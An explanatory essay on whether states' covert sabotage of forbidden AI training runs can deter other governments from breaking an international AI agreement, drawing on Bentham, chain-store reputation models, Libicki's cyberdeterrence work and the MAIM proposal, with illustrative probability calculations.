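# Can secret sabotage deter other states from breaking an AI agreement?

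## What deterrence an AI agreement would need, and what covert sabotage is

Under an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), governments would forgo the most capable systems they could build. Some would be tempted to cheat, so the agreement's drafters have to decide how to respond to violations. Proposed responses range from inspections and sanctions to attacks on the forbidden project, some of which a state could carry out in secret.

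Suppose a state that has signed the agreement begins a forbidden training run, the long computation that turns data into an AI model. Another state learns of the run and secretly corrupts it. The model comes out useless, the engineers suspect a fault in their own code, and only the saboteur knows the real cause. A third government, which has heard nothing of this, is deciding whether to start a run of its own. The sabotage has stopped one project, but it is much less clear whether it can have any effect on the third government.

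### Deterrence, punishment and denial

Deterrence means discouraging an act through the prospect of its consequences. *General deterrence* discourages all potential violators through what they expect to happen to violators. *Specific deterrence* discourages one violator from continuing or repeating a violation through what has already happened to it. A speeding fine can do both, because the driver who pays it slows down, and so do other drivers who know that the police hand out fines. An AI agreement needs general deterrence most, because even one successful violation might be too many.

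The *enforcer* is the state or group of states that acts against violations. An *onlooker* is a state that could break the agreement and has not itself suffered for doing so, like the third government above. An enforcer can influence an onlooker's decision through *punishment*, which makes a project's owner suffer for having tried, or *denial*, which stops the project from succeeding. Trade sanctions after a violation are punishment. Sabotage is mostly denial, but it also punishes the owner, who loses the money and months spent on the run.

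Denial can succeed without deterring anyone, because deterrence of either kind requires somebody to expect a hostile response. In the opening case, the enforcer got what it wanted from that one run, but the builder expects no hostile response, so it will look for the bug and try again. If it fails often enough it may give up, but only because the engineering seems too hard.

### A hidden author and a hidden attack

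Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer (2025), in *Sand in the gears*, define sabotage as using friction, meaning the ordinary faults and quarrels of any organisation, to degrade a system's performance from within. For an AI agreement, *covert sabotage* is deliberate damage to a project by a state that hides its role, and sometimes hides that an attack happened.

Sabotage can hide who carried out an attack, or hide that there was an attack at all. Rovner and colleagues draw a related distinction between covert operations, in which the victim may notice the problem but cannot establish who caused it, and clandestine ones, in which the victim notices nothing wrong. In their example from the 1970s, explosives damaged a reactor core bound for Iraq while it sat in a French port. This was clearly an attack, but the attacker was hidden, though reports pointed to Israel. When the attack itself is hidden,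 the victim sees the damage and takes it for a malfunction. Stuxnet, the computer virus that damaged uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, is the best-known example of sabotage by software.

If a saboteur hides only its identity, other states can still learn that forbidden projects get attacked, and they can guess who is responsible. If it also hides the attack, they can at most hear a rumour that someone's project went badly.

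Victims of sabotage often remain unsure of the cause even after they know something is wrong, and governments sometimes see sabotage where there was none. After a train derailed in India in 2016 and killed 151 people, ministers spoke of sabotage and conspiracy, but forensic reports later ruled out explosives. Some saboteurs want the victim to find out, to show how far they can reach. Some victims recognise an attack but keep quiet, to gain time to rebuild their defences and to avoid public pressure to retaliate. A state breaking an AI agreement would have another reason to keep quiet, since complaining about the sabotage would mean admitting to the project.

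Secrecy also limits what sabotage can do. Rovner and colleagues argue that an operation large enough to matter strategically runs a high risk of discovery, while one small enough to stay hidden is likely to achieve little. They conclude that sabotage works best in support of other policies. Sabotage alone is unlikely to succeed against a government committed to its nuclear programme, because the government can replace faulty parts and find other suppliers. A committed AI programme could presumably do much the same. Covert sabotage is therefore better at delaying a project than ending it, so it matters more whether it also discourages anyone.

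### What an agreement would forbid

The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would delay artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. They expect this could take decades.

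The draft's central rule limits the number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model. Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need approval, and inspectors would monitor the run. Above 10^24, the draft prohibits training. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds a lower limit of 10^23 for post-training, the further training a model gets after its main run. These limits are strict by current standards. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the limit, and by MIRI's account developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025.

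Computation leaves few traces, so the draft would control the hardware that performs it. Members would move any cluster of more than 16 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, or their equivalent into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would search for existing chips, and inspectors would track new ones from the few factories that make them.

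The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because these would let a developer reach the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today could be trained under the 10^24 ceiling in a little over four years, unless the research stopped. The draft's enforcement article allows sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military operations against a project.

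No such agreement is in force, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for one does not yet exist. Diplomacy in late 2026 has focused on milder measures. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to verify their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which has no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web. The United States and China, the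 two states on which MIRI's draft depends, did not sign it.

States can threaten sabotage without a treaty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a world in which rivals slow one another's AI projects by such threats alone, much as in the 2025 proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

### Who could break it

The two sources of danger Scher and colleagues name are countries that stay outside the agreement and secret state-backed projects in countries that have joined. How many governments could pose these dangers depends on how hard it is to build a dangerous model, and two findings from December 2026 suggest that building one is getting easier.

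One concerns models with open weights, which anybody can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best open models with the first publicly available closed models to reach the same scores on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about four months, measured by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Raschka notes that closed laboratories may have had equally good models in private for longer, so the true lag is probably greater.

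A government with almost no AI industry can therefore start from a model as good as the best ones sold publicly a few months ago. It would still need chips and skilled people to improve the model, but it would skip the most expensive stage of the work. The draft's limit on post-training would constrain a state that took this route, if inspectors could find its chips.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some took considerably less. Outsiders had generally assumed that the models took more. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this very bad news for agreements that rely on checking computation,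 since unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to be dangerous. A commenter in the same thread concluded that covert projects are easier than planners had supposed, and that a pause could not last as long.

That goes somewhat too far. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" allows for the largest Claude models having used more. He guessed that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that a developer using the newer methods would still need about 10^26 to match it. Even a run of 10^26 FLOP is 100 times the ceiling in MIRI's draft and would need far more than 16 chips. The disclosure reduces the size of the cluster that inspectors have to find, but the cluster would still be large.

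Neither finding gives a count of states. The two open models that Raschka singles out come from China and the United States, and in 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that if those two countries stopped, the next closest developer would need a couple of years to catch up. Few governments, then, could train a model near the frontier now. Many more could exceed one of the draft's limits by assembling a few dozen chips, though most of them would still be far from superintelligence.

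If only two or three governments could break an agreement, an enforcer could watch each of them and deal with each in private. As more governments become able to do so, the enforcer has to influence some whose plans it has not discovered, and specific deterrence cannot do that.

### Whether informed states need deterring

Some people doubt that an agreement would need much enforcement. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the usual premises of those who want the United States to race to superintelligence: it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states are rational, well informed and intent above all on survival. They conclude from these premises that the United States should not race. Rivals who understood the stakes might attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat the armies of great powers could also destroy its owner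 if the owner lost control of it. And the few people who did control it could overturn their own country's political order.

A race is then a *trust dilemma*, a game in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Each state therefore does best by matching the other, holding back if the other holds back (10 against 2) and racing if the other races (1 against 0).

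Suppose one state thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, about 11 per cent. The numbers are only illustrative, but they help explain why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still be enough: the worse the race looks, the less trust the states need. They think military enforcement would rarely be necessary because, once leaders understand the danger, the spectre of war "may be enforcement enough". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, took a different view in 2023, writing that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

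That last phrase concedes that deterrence plays a part, since leaders who hold back for fear of war have been deterred, even if nobody has drawn up a list of penalties. The argument also depends on every capable government seeing the game in the same way, and a government could reasonably see it differently. Katzke and Futerman give an example. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. A US government that cares only about national survival will then go ahead. They answer that an agreement can lower the 20 per cent. That is right, but it does not address a government that trusts its engineers and wants the benefits of superintelligence.

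For such a government, racing alone might score 12 instead of 2. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other side does, and no amount of verification changes that. A state that is sure somebody else is racing does better to race too, so one such government is enough to break up an agreement that all the other states would have kept.

Sabotage could make racing less attractive to the dissenter. Suppose that everyone else holds back, that an enforcer ruins the dissenter's project with probability *q*, and that a ruined project leaves the dissenter with 7, which is the 10 it started with minus 3 for the wasted effort. Racing is then worth 12(1 − *q*) + 7*q*, or 12 − 5*q*, which falls below 10 once *q* exceeds 40 per cent. Without the loss of 3, racing would stay attractive at any *q* below 100 per cent, so denial deters only because a failed attempt leaves the dissenter worse off. Heavier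 penalties would lower the threshold, up to a point. Katzke and Futerman remark that no realistic commitment between states can alter the payoffs when a state believes its survival is at stake, and the chance of failure would matter more to such a government than any fine or embargo.

The *q* in this sum is the dissenter's own estimate. Even if an enforcer could ruin nine projects in ten, a government that puts the figure at one in ten will still start its run.

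## The view that punishment nobody sees deters nobody else

A government can estimate its chances of being sabotaged by looking at what happened to others that tried to break the agreement. An enforcer that hides its punishments removes this evidence. On this view, it therefore does not deter other governments, however many projects it stops. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham gave the classic statement of the view, writing about criminals.

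### Bentham on real and apparent punishment

In *The Rationale of Punishment* (1830), Bentham compares punishment to an expense that a legislator takes on in the hope of a profit. The expense is the offender's suffering, which counts as a loss because the offender belongs to the community too, and the profit is the prevention of crimes. He distinguishes the real punishment, what the offender goes through, from the apparent punishment, what a person tempted to offend expects to go through. Since the real punishment causes the suffering and the apparent punishment prevents the crimes, a legislator should make the first as small and the second as great as possible. Bentham writes that if hanging a man in effigy frightened people as much as hanging him in person, it would be folly or cruelty ever to hang anyone.

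Bentham imagines a system in which the authorities constantly punish offenders and "nobody else knew of it". The offenders would suffer as much as ever, but the public would see no punishment. He thinks such a system would bring only an "inconsiderable benefit", from disabling some offenders and reforming others.

Bentham could call the benefit of disabling an offender small because he had ordinary crime in mind, where disabling one thief leaves all the other thieves at work. Sverdlik (2025), in *Bentham's Project of Applied Ethics, c. 1780*, explains that Bentham took deterring other people to be the chief purpose of punishment, since one offender's punishment can influence many more people than the offender. An AI agreement has few potential violators, and a single successful violation might be disastrous, so disabling one violator could be a large benefit. Bentham's view that unseen punishment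 deters nobody else still applies, because other governments cannot fear a punishment they have never heard of.

The text has some limits as an authority. Bentham wrote the manuscripts mostly between 1776 and 1778. Etienne Dumont edited them and translated them into French, and Richard Smith translated part of the French back into English for the 1830 edition, so it is uncertain how much of the wording is Bentham's. Sverdlik also points out that Bentham had no data on how many crimes any punishment prevented. He reasoned from his beliefs about how offenders think.

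Bentham's imaginary case is also more extreme than most proposals for covert sabotage. The offenders do not know that any penalty exists, so punishment comes to each of them as an "unforeseen evil". Bentham says people can learn of a punishment from the law's announcement of it or from seeing it carried out in public, and in this case neither happens. An agreement that published its penalties and hid only their use would still have the announcement. Some people think the announcement is enough to deter, but Bentham's case does not settle whether they are right.

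He did believe that common offenders needed to see punishment. The book argues that transporting convicts to Australia barely affected potential offenders in England, who "neither read nor reflect" and responded only to suffering they could watch. Governments do read, so an enforcer would not need to punish where they could watch, but it would still need to let them find out about the punishment.

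An enforcer that followed Bentham's advice would do roughly the opposite of covert sabotage, causing little damage and letting other states believe it had caused a lot. Bentham proposed punishing forgers by putting an iron spike shaped like a pen through the hand, with the part the crowd could see thicker than the part in the flesh. An enforcer could get a similar effect by hinting that it had caused rivals' accidental failures. Sverdlik objects that an offender or an official might reveal the trick with the spike. An enforcer that claimed credit for accidents would run the same risk, since the rivals' engineers might find the real fault.

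### How an onlooker counts hidden punishments

A small calculation shows how much visibility can matter. Suppose a government values a successful violation at 10, sabotage of its project at −20, and holding back at 0. If it puts the chance of sabotage at *p*, a violation is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 10 − 30*p*, so it will violate the agreement if *p* is below one third.

Suppose an onlooker starts by estimating that the enforcer punishes one fifth of violations, and holds this estimate about as firmly as if it had watched five violations and seen one punished. Statisticians write this belief as a Beta(1,4) distribution, where the 1 stands for punished violations and the 4 for unpunished ones. The onlooker then updates its estimate by adding each new case to the tally and dividing the punished violations by the total.

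| What the onlooker sees | Its estimate of the chance of sabotage | What a violation is worth to it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1/5 (20%) | +4.0 | Violates |
| Two violations, with the punishment in the open | 3/7 (43%) | −2.9 | Holds back |
| Two violations, with the punishment hidden | 1/7 (14%) | +5.7 | Violates |

The enforcer ruins two projects in each of the last two rows. When it does so openly, the onlooker counts three punished violations out of seven and doesn't cheat. When it hides the sabotage, the onlooker counts two more governments that broke the rules and got away with it, which leaves it more willing to cheat than if it had heard nothing. Starting from one punished violation in five, two open punishments are enough to deter this onlooker, but after two hidden ones it takes three open ones.

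The size of the effect depends on how firmly the onlooker holds its opinion. If it began with the same estimate of one fifth, but held it as firmly as if it had already watched fifty violations, two open punishments would raise that estimate only to 23 per cent, and the enforcer would need eleven to deter it. There may never be eleven violations of an AI agreement. Firm opinions can also help the enforcer. An onlooker that began at 40 per cent with the same firmness would still be at 38 per cent after two hidden punishments, and would still be deterred. Hiding punishment therefore does the most harm early in an agreement, when governments have little experience of it.

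The bottom row of the table also assumes that the onlooker knows about the violations and that it takes the absence of a visible punishment to mean the violator succeeded. If a government hides its project and the enforcer hides the sabotage, an onlooker that hears of neither stays at one fifth, so the sabotage has no effect on the onlooker. An onlooker that does know about the project might notice that the project failed.

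### Why an enforcer would want others to see

Economists studying price wars came to a similar conclusion from the enforcer's side. In 1978 the German economist Reinhard Selten described a chain store with a branch in each of many towns. One town at a time, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If the rival opens, the chain can either share the market or start a price war that hurts them both. Fighting in the first few towns seems the obvious way to frighten off rivals in the rest.

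Selten showed that fighting early rivals does not deter later ones if everybody knows the chain's interests exactly. In the last town there are no later rivals to frighten, so the chain will share the market, and the last rival, knowing this, will open a store. Nothing the chain does in the second-to-last town can change that, so it has no reason to fight there either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out the odd implication that a rival that had watched the chain fight every previous entrant would still expect it to give way.

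This changes if rivals see a small chance that the chain prefers fighting to sharing, as Kreps and Wilson (1982) suppose in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*. Even a chain that dislikes price wars then has a reason to start one, because fighting keeps rivals unsure, while sharing even once ends their doubt. If rivals put the chance at just one in a thousand, they still stay out as long as more than ten towns remain. Milgrom and Roberts get much the same result by supposing a small chance that the chain follows a fixed rule, such as always fighting. In their model, the chain fights because of what later rivals will expect, not to get rid of the current one.

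The gain from fighting can be large. In one of Kreps and Wilson's illustrations, each rival earns ½ if the chain shares the market, loses ½ in a price war, and believes there is a one-in-ten chance that the chain likes to fight. Suppose there are ten towns, and the chain earns 2 where nobody opens, 0 where it shares and −1 where it fights. The first seven rivals then stay out. If the first one opened anyway, a price war would cost the chain 1 but keep the next six rivals out, which is worth 12. If the chain gave in, every later rival would open and the chain would earn nothing more.

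These results depend on both papers' assumption that later rivals see every earlier move. Anyone who fights for the sake of reputation therefore has no reason to fight in secret. Suppose the chain could fight its first price war secretly, as a saboteur can. The next rival would see that a shop had opened and would think the chain had let it. In Kreps and Wilson's model, one surrender convinces all later rivals that the chain is weak, and nothing it does afterwards changes their minds. The chain would have paid 1 for the fight and still lost the 12, so it would have done better to give in.

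Kreps and Wilson find the same behaviour when the chain faces a single rival that gets a new chance to open in each town. This case fits sabotage that only the target recognises. The enforcer can build a reputation with the target, which is specific deterrence, but not with onlookers.

Unlike a chain store, which gains nothing from a price war in the town where it happens, an enforcer of an AI agreement benefits directly from sabotage because it stops a project that the enforcer thinks dangerous. The enforcer would therefore often have reason to act even if nobody ever heard of it, and secrecy removes only its other reason, deterring other states. Losing that reason matters most for small violations. A training run slightly over the limit may be too minor to justify a risky operation for its own sake. An enforcer that cared about its reputation might act anyway, as a lesson to others, but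 one that worked only in secret would be inclined to let it pass. Other governments would need no lesson if they were certain that the enforcer would always act, but they are unlikely to be certain, because sabotage can lead to war and depends on skills they cannot inspect.

In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the chain only needs to push a rival's earnings below what the rival could make elsewhere; it does not have to drive the rival out of business. Rovner and colleagues think sabotage can usually do no more than delay a project, but even a delay could discourage other states if they saw how much it had hurt the target. The model also allows for rivals that would open even if they were sure of a price war, and no demonstration will deter a government like that.

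Kreps and Wilson write that when the aim is deterrence, "the appearance and not the reality" of a profitable fight may be what matters. Bentham made a similar point about punishment.

### What an onlooker must learn

Rivals in the chain-store game learn everything they need for free. Governments watching an AI agreement would have to find out four things before another state's punishment gave them a reason to hold back:

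1. Another state violated the agreement.
2. Somebody punished it.
3. The punishment was for the violation.
4. The same would happen to them.

In *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* (2009), a RAND study for the US Air Force, Martin Libicki worked through many of the obstacles. He examined how a state should respond to a cyberattack, and in particular whether it should respond with one of its own. The parallel with an AI agreement is not exact, but in both cases the offence and the punishment may be hard to see.

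Libicki notes that third parties may not believe the retaliating state was attacked in the first place. A forbidden training run is at least as hard to see from outside as such an attack, so an enforcer would probably have to show some evidence of it. The enforcer would also have to make clear which rule the violator broke. The first difficulty Libicki raises about retaliating for computer espionage is explaining what exactly was objectionable: the spying itself, the amount of it, or the mess the spies left behind. Similarly, a state that lost an AI project might have exceeded the computing limit, hidden its chips or carried out forbidden research, and onlookers would want to know which of these had led to the attack.

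Even the target may not know that it has been punished. Libicki writes that deterrence requires a state to be able to tell punishment from its absence, which is rarely a problem in other domains but can be one with computers. A state that does not respond to an attack may lack the will, the ability or a suitable occasion. Another state that sees no response to a violation cannot tell which of these is the reason, and it would be encouraged to cheat if it assumed a lack of will or ability.

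Even a punishment that is plain to see can be misread. Libicki imagines the target government wondering why it was singled out, and why now. It might blame a trade dispute, a quarrel inside the attacker's bureaucracy, or the attacker's wish to please a third state. Other states know less than the target does and could easily reach the same conclusion. Libicki gives the example of Israel's policy towards Hamas. Israel meant to retaliate for terrorism, but it also struck whenever it had a good opportunity, so its enemies probably concluded that it would target them whatever they did, which left them no reason to behave differently. Delay has a similar effect, because calling an attack retaliation begins to look like an excuse when the attack comes long after the offence. An enforcer that waited a year for its chance to sabotage a project would have this problem.

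Last, an onlooker has to believe that the same thing would happen to it. Libicki warns that one act of retaliation does not establish a general rule. Other states may think that nobody will catch them, that their defences are better, or that the enforcer treats weak and strong states differently. Unlike price wars, cyberattacks also become less effective with use, because the victim can find and repair the flaw that an attack exploited. An onlooker that learns how an enforcer ruined one project might therefore conclude that the method will not work again.

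These doubts compound. Libicki lists five things that must all happen before a state suffers for an attack: the victim must detect it, identify the culprit, judge the attack serious enough, strike back and cause real pain. Suppose an enforcer has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at each step, independent of the others. Its chance of succeeding at all five is about 32.8 per cent, just below the one-third chance that would deter the government in the earlier example.

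Libicki also asks whether retaliation should be visible, and he sees arguments on both sides. He thinks retaliation that only the two states know about makes sense when the original attack was not public or when the evidence cannot be released. It also lets the punished government drop the matter, because its own public is not demanding revenge. But to keep retaliation secret, a state must avoid some targets, such as power plants, or hit them in ways that do not look like an attack, which fails to communicate its displeasure. Intelligence agencies that never have to defend their conclusions in public may act on weak ones. Secrecy also relies on the discretion of the original attacker. The benefits he lists all concern the two states involved, and he does not claim that secret retaliation deters others.

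Libicki does suggest that the state that punishes could stay anonymous. If some states were willing to retaliate for attacks on others, a potential attacker would only need to believe that attacking anyone has bad consequences, without knowing who would inflict them. An enforcer of an AI agreement would therefore lose much less deterrence by hiding its identity than by hiding the attack. An anonymous enforcer cannot easily explain its actions, though, so other states may still wonder whether the punishment was for the violation. Libicki adds that the punished state may blame the original victim anyway and hit back at it.

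### Inferring an enforcer from other states' failures

The weakness in this view is that other states can learn from results as well as from punishments. If one government after another tries to build a forbidden system and none succeeds, the others may suspect sabotage, even if every failure looks like an accident.

Suppose an onlooker thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a hidden enforcer exists and ruins every project, and that half of all projects would succeed without one. Each failure it learns of is then twice as likely if the enforcer exists as if it does not. Even without seeing any sabotage, the onlooker puts the chance of an enforcer at one third after one failure, one half after two, and two thirds after three. If only one project in ten would succeed without an enforcer, the onlooker learns much less from each failure. Three failures raise the chance from 20 to about 26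 per cent, and it takes fourteen to raise it above one half.

The inference is therefore sound only if the onlooker knows that other states have tried to break the agreement and would hear about it if any had succeeded. If no state has tried, the absence of successes is no evidence about enforcement. Similarly, in Kreps and Wilson's model, rivals learn nothing about the chain store from a town where no rival opened a shop. This is a problem for an AI agreement because the better states comply, the fewer attempts there are to learn from, and those that do occur are usually secret. A government that had trained a model somewhat above the limit would also have every reason to hide it, so an absence of known successes may mean only that the states that succeeded kept it secret.

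To infer sabotage from failed projects, an onlooking state most needs a good idea of how often such projects succeed without interference. It has one for ordinary large models, because developers have trained dozens of them and a competent team following a known recipe should end up with a working model. If several such teams failed, sabotage would be a reasonable explanation. But nobody knows how hard superintelligence is to build, so a string of failures could simply mean that it is very hard. Onlookers are therefore least able to detect a hidden enforcer when it stops superintelligence projects, which are the ones that matter most.

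A state that mistakes the effects of sabotage for technical difficulty may also be discouraged, but only until it finds a reason to think its own engineers could do better. Fear of sabotage is harder to overcome with new engineering, though better security might reduce it.

Onlookers can also suspect sabotage where there is none, much as Indian ministers did after the 2016 derailment. A government that had heard rumours of sabotage might blame the enforcer for a rival's ordinary bug, and the enforcer would then gain some deterrence from a failure it did not cause.

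An enforcer that wants to stay hidden also has an interest in keeping other states from inferring that sabotage is happening. Its sabotage is best disguised when projects seem to fail about as often as they would have anyway. If it ruins every project that other states know about, they will eventually recognize the pattern, but if it lets a few succeed as cover, it allows the violations it was meant to prevent.

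## The view that a known threat is enough, even if each act stays secret

An enforcer could announce that it sabotages forbidden projects and hide only the individual attacks. Other governments would then know about the threat, unlike the public in Bentham's imaginary case, but they could never tell which failures the enforcer had caused.

The best-known proposal that relies on such a threat is MAIM, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower dared to launch nuclear weapons because the other could still strike back.

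### The escalation ladder

MAIM threatens to disable a rival's project before the rival can finish it, whereas MAD threatens retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks as an escalation ladder, from the quietest to the most violent. A worried state starts with espionage, to learn what its rival is building. It may then try covert sabotage, which damages the project in ways that look like ordinary faults. If that fails, it can launch cyberattacks that the rival will recognise as attacks. The next steps are missile strikes on data centres, as a last resort, and then wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

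According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique of the proposal, an escalation ladder gives the target a chance to back down before things get worse and lets the attacker find out whether less drastic methods are enough.

### Why the threat might need no demonstration

The case for MAIM starts from what rivals stand to lose. If one state gains sole control of superintelligence, it may be able to disarm the others. If it loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. Either prospect gives its rivals a strong motive to stop the project.

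States also have the means, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. The most advanced projects need billions of dollars of hardware, in data centres that are too large and too hot to bury easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money that it needs for the race.

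A government thinking of building superintelligence can work this out without having seen anyone else's project fail. MAIM therefore has an answer to the chain-store argument, in which a chain that disliked price wars had to fight early rivals in full view to frighten off later ones. Now suppose everybody knows that a second chain would rather fight than share the market, even in the last town. The last rival stays out, and so does every rival before it, so the chain never has to fight and needs no reputation. A state that expects a rival's superintelligence to destroy or subjugate it is in the same position as the second chain.

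Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect MAIM to arise by default, "without lengthy treaty negotiations", once states recognise their situation. They expect states to break treaties that have no force behind them, but they do not rule out agreements. Hendrycks and Khoja write that the simplest forms of MAIM need no treaty and that the more stable forms include verification. They also think wary governments would refuse to halt development unless somebody could detect and stop violations. On this account, sabotage could make an AI agreement enforceable.

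The argument assumes that other states know the enforcer's interests and abilities. The enforcer's interests are fairly clear when a state is trying to build a superintelligence but much less clear when the violation is small, and its abilities are even harder to know.

### A public policy with secret uses

Hendrycks and colleagues write that each side's readiness to sabotage "must be common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows of it, knows that the others know of it, and so on. They want this so that nobody misreads an attack and escalates needlessly.

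Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, in which a state holds back only if it expects the other to do so, gives another reason. Suppose China fears sabotage and has quietly decided not to race. The United States doesn't know this and still expects China to race, so it races. The threat restrains both only if each knows that the other has taken it seriously.

Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend that states improve their cyberattacks, and they see it as an advantage that some leave few signs and cause little diplomatic trouble. But an attack that leaves few signs cannot add much to common knowledge, so this recommendation is in tension with their recommendation to build common knowledge.

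A public threat and secret attacks do not strictly contradict each other, because a state can announce that it is ready to attack and still hide each attack. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the proposal's creators that introduces it, says that the United States must make clear that destabilising projects will provoke retaliation. Railways do something similar when they put up posters warning that plain-clothes inspectors check tickets, so that passengers know the policy but not who the inspectors are.

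Passengers believe the posters partly because they sometimes see an inspector fine somebody. If every attack under MAIM stayed secret, other states would see no comparable enforcement. The announcement would still make the rule known, and a government that discovered sabotage would have a good idea of the reason for it, which removes one of the doubts that Libicki raised about retaliation. But other states could not learn from the announcement whether the enforcer can carry out its threat or ever has.

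The threat is probably not common knowledge yet, either. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that MAIM works only if governments already believe in it, and that there may always be someone who has not heard of it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written in early 2026, Michael Mazarr of RAND reports little sign of that belief in Washington or Beijing. He found that American officials assumed they were ahead and would stay there, while Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which defeat was not approaching. A government that expects no decisive moment has no reason to fear that its rival will attack to prevent one.

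### Weapons that lose their value when shown

Nuclear powers could easily prove their abilities. They tested bombs openly, Soviet leaders paraded missiles through Red Square, and each superpower let the other's satellites watch its forces. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) explain in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that this openness did them little harm, because an enemy that knows all about a missile still cannot be sure of stopping it.

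A cyberattack usually relies on a weakness that the victim has not noticed. To prove that it could ruin a particular project, an enforcer would have to give enough detail for the project's engineers to find the weakness and fix it. Gartzke and Lindsay note that Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and that patches followed within weeks of its discovery. They conclude that "secret capabilities cannot deter" and that states do better to use cyberweapons than to threaten with them. Other covert action has less of this problem. President Nixon publicly disavowed a bombing campaign in Cambodia but could still use it to send a private signal, because knowing about the bombers did not stop them.

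An enforcer could issue a general warning and keep the details secret, but Gartzke and Lindsay point out that a state without the weapons to carry it out can issue the same warning, so others can't tell a vague threat from a bluff. This helps weak enforcers, whom others may mistake for strong ones, and hurts strong enforcers.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the enforcer has the skills it hints at. A skilled enforcer would ruin 80 per cent of forbidden projects, and an unskilled one would ruin none. The government then puts the chance of losing its project at 48 per cent. That is enough to deter the dissenting government from the earlier example, which gave up once the chance of ruin passed 40 per cent. But a keener government that valued success at 16 instead of 12 would give up only above 67 per cent. The vague threat would not deter that government, but proof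 of skill would, because it would raise the government's estimate to 80 per cent.

A reputation for skill can narrow the gap. Gartzke and Lindsay acknowledge that the United States probably gained some general deterrence from the exposure of Stuxnet and from Edward Snowden's leaks of American surveillance methods. But the United States did not intend either disclosure, and both ruined methods that had taken years to develop, so an enforcer would rarely want to build its reputation this way.

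Hendrycks and Khoja think vagueness can be an asset. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly what would count. No rival has brought down the American power grid. The example shows that a threat can work without a precise trigger, but everyone has seen the weapons behind this one. It supports a version of MAIM in which the enforcer hides its sabotage and relies on its missiles to make its threats credible. Most of the deterrence would then come from governments' fear that the enforcer would turn to open attacks if the secret ones failed.

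### Failed training runs

Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this gives an attacker cover. The unpredictability also makes it hard for the target to understand what happened.

Suppose a project's engineers think there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will sabotage their run, and that a sabotaged run always disappoints. If 30 per cent of unsabotaged runs also disappoint, a bad result raises their estimate to only 27 per cent. If only 2 per cent do, it raises their estimate to 85 per cent. An attacker that hides sabotage among ordinary failures therefore has to accept that the target will probably blame itself.

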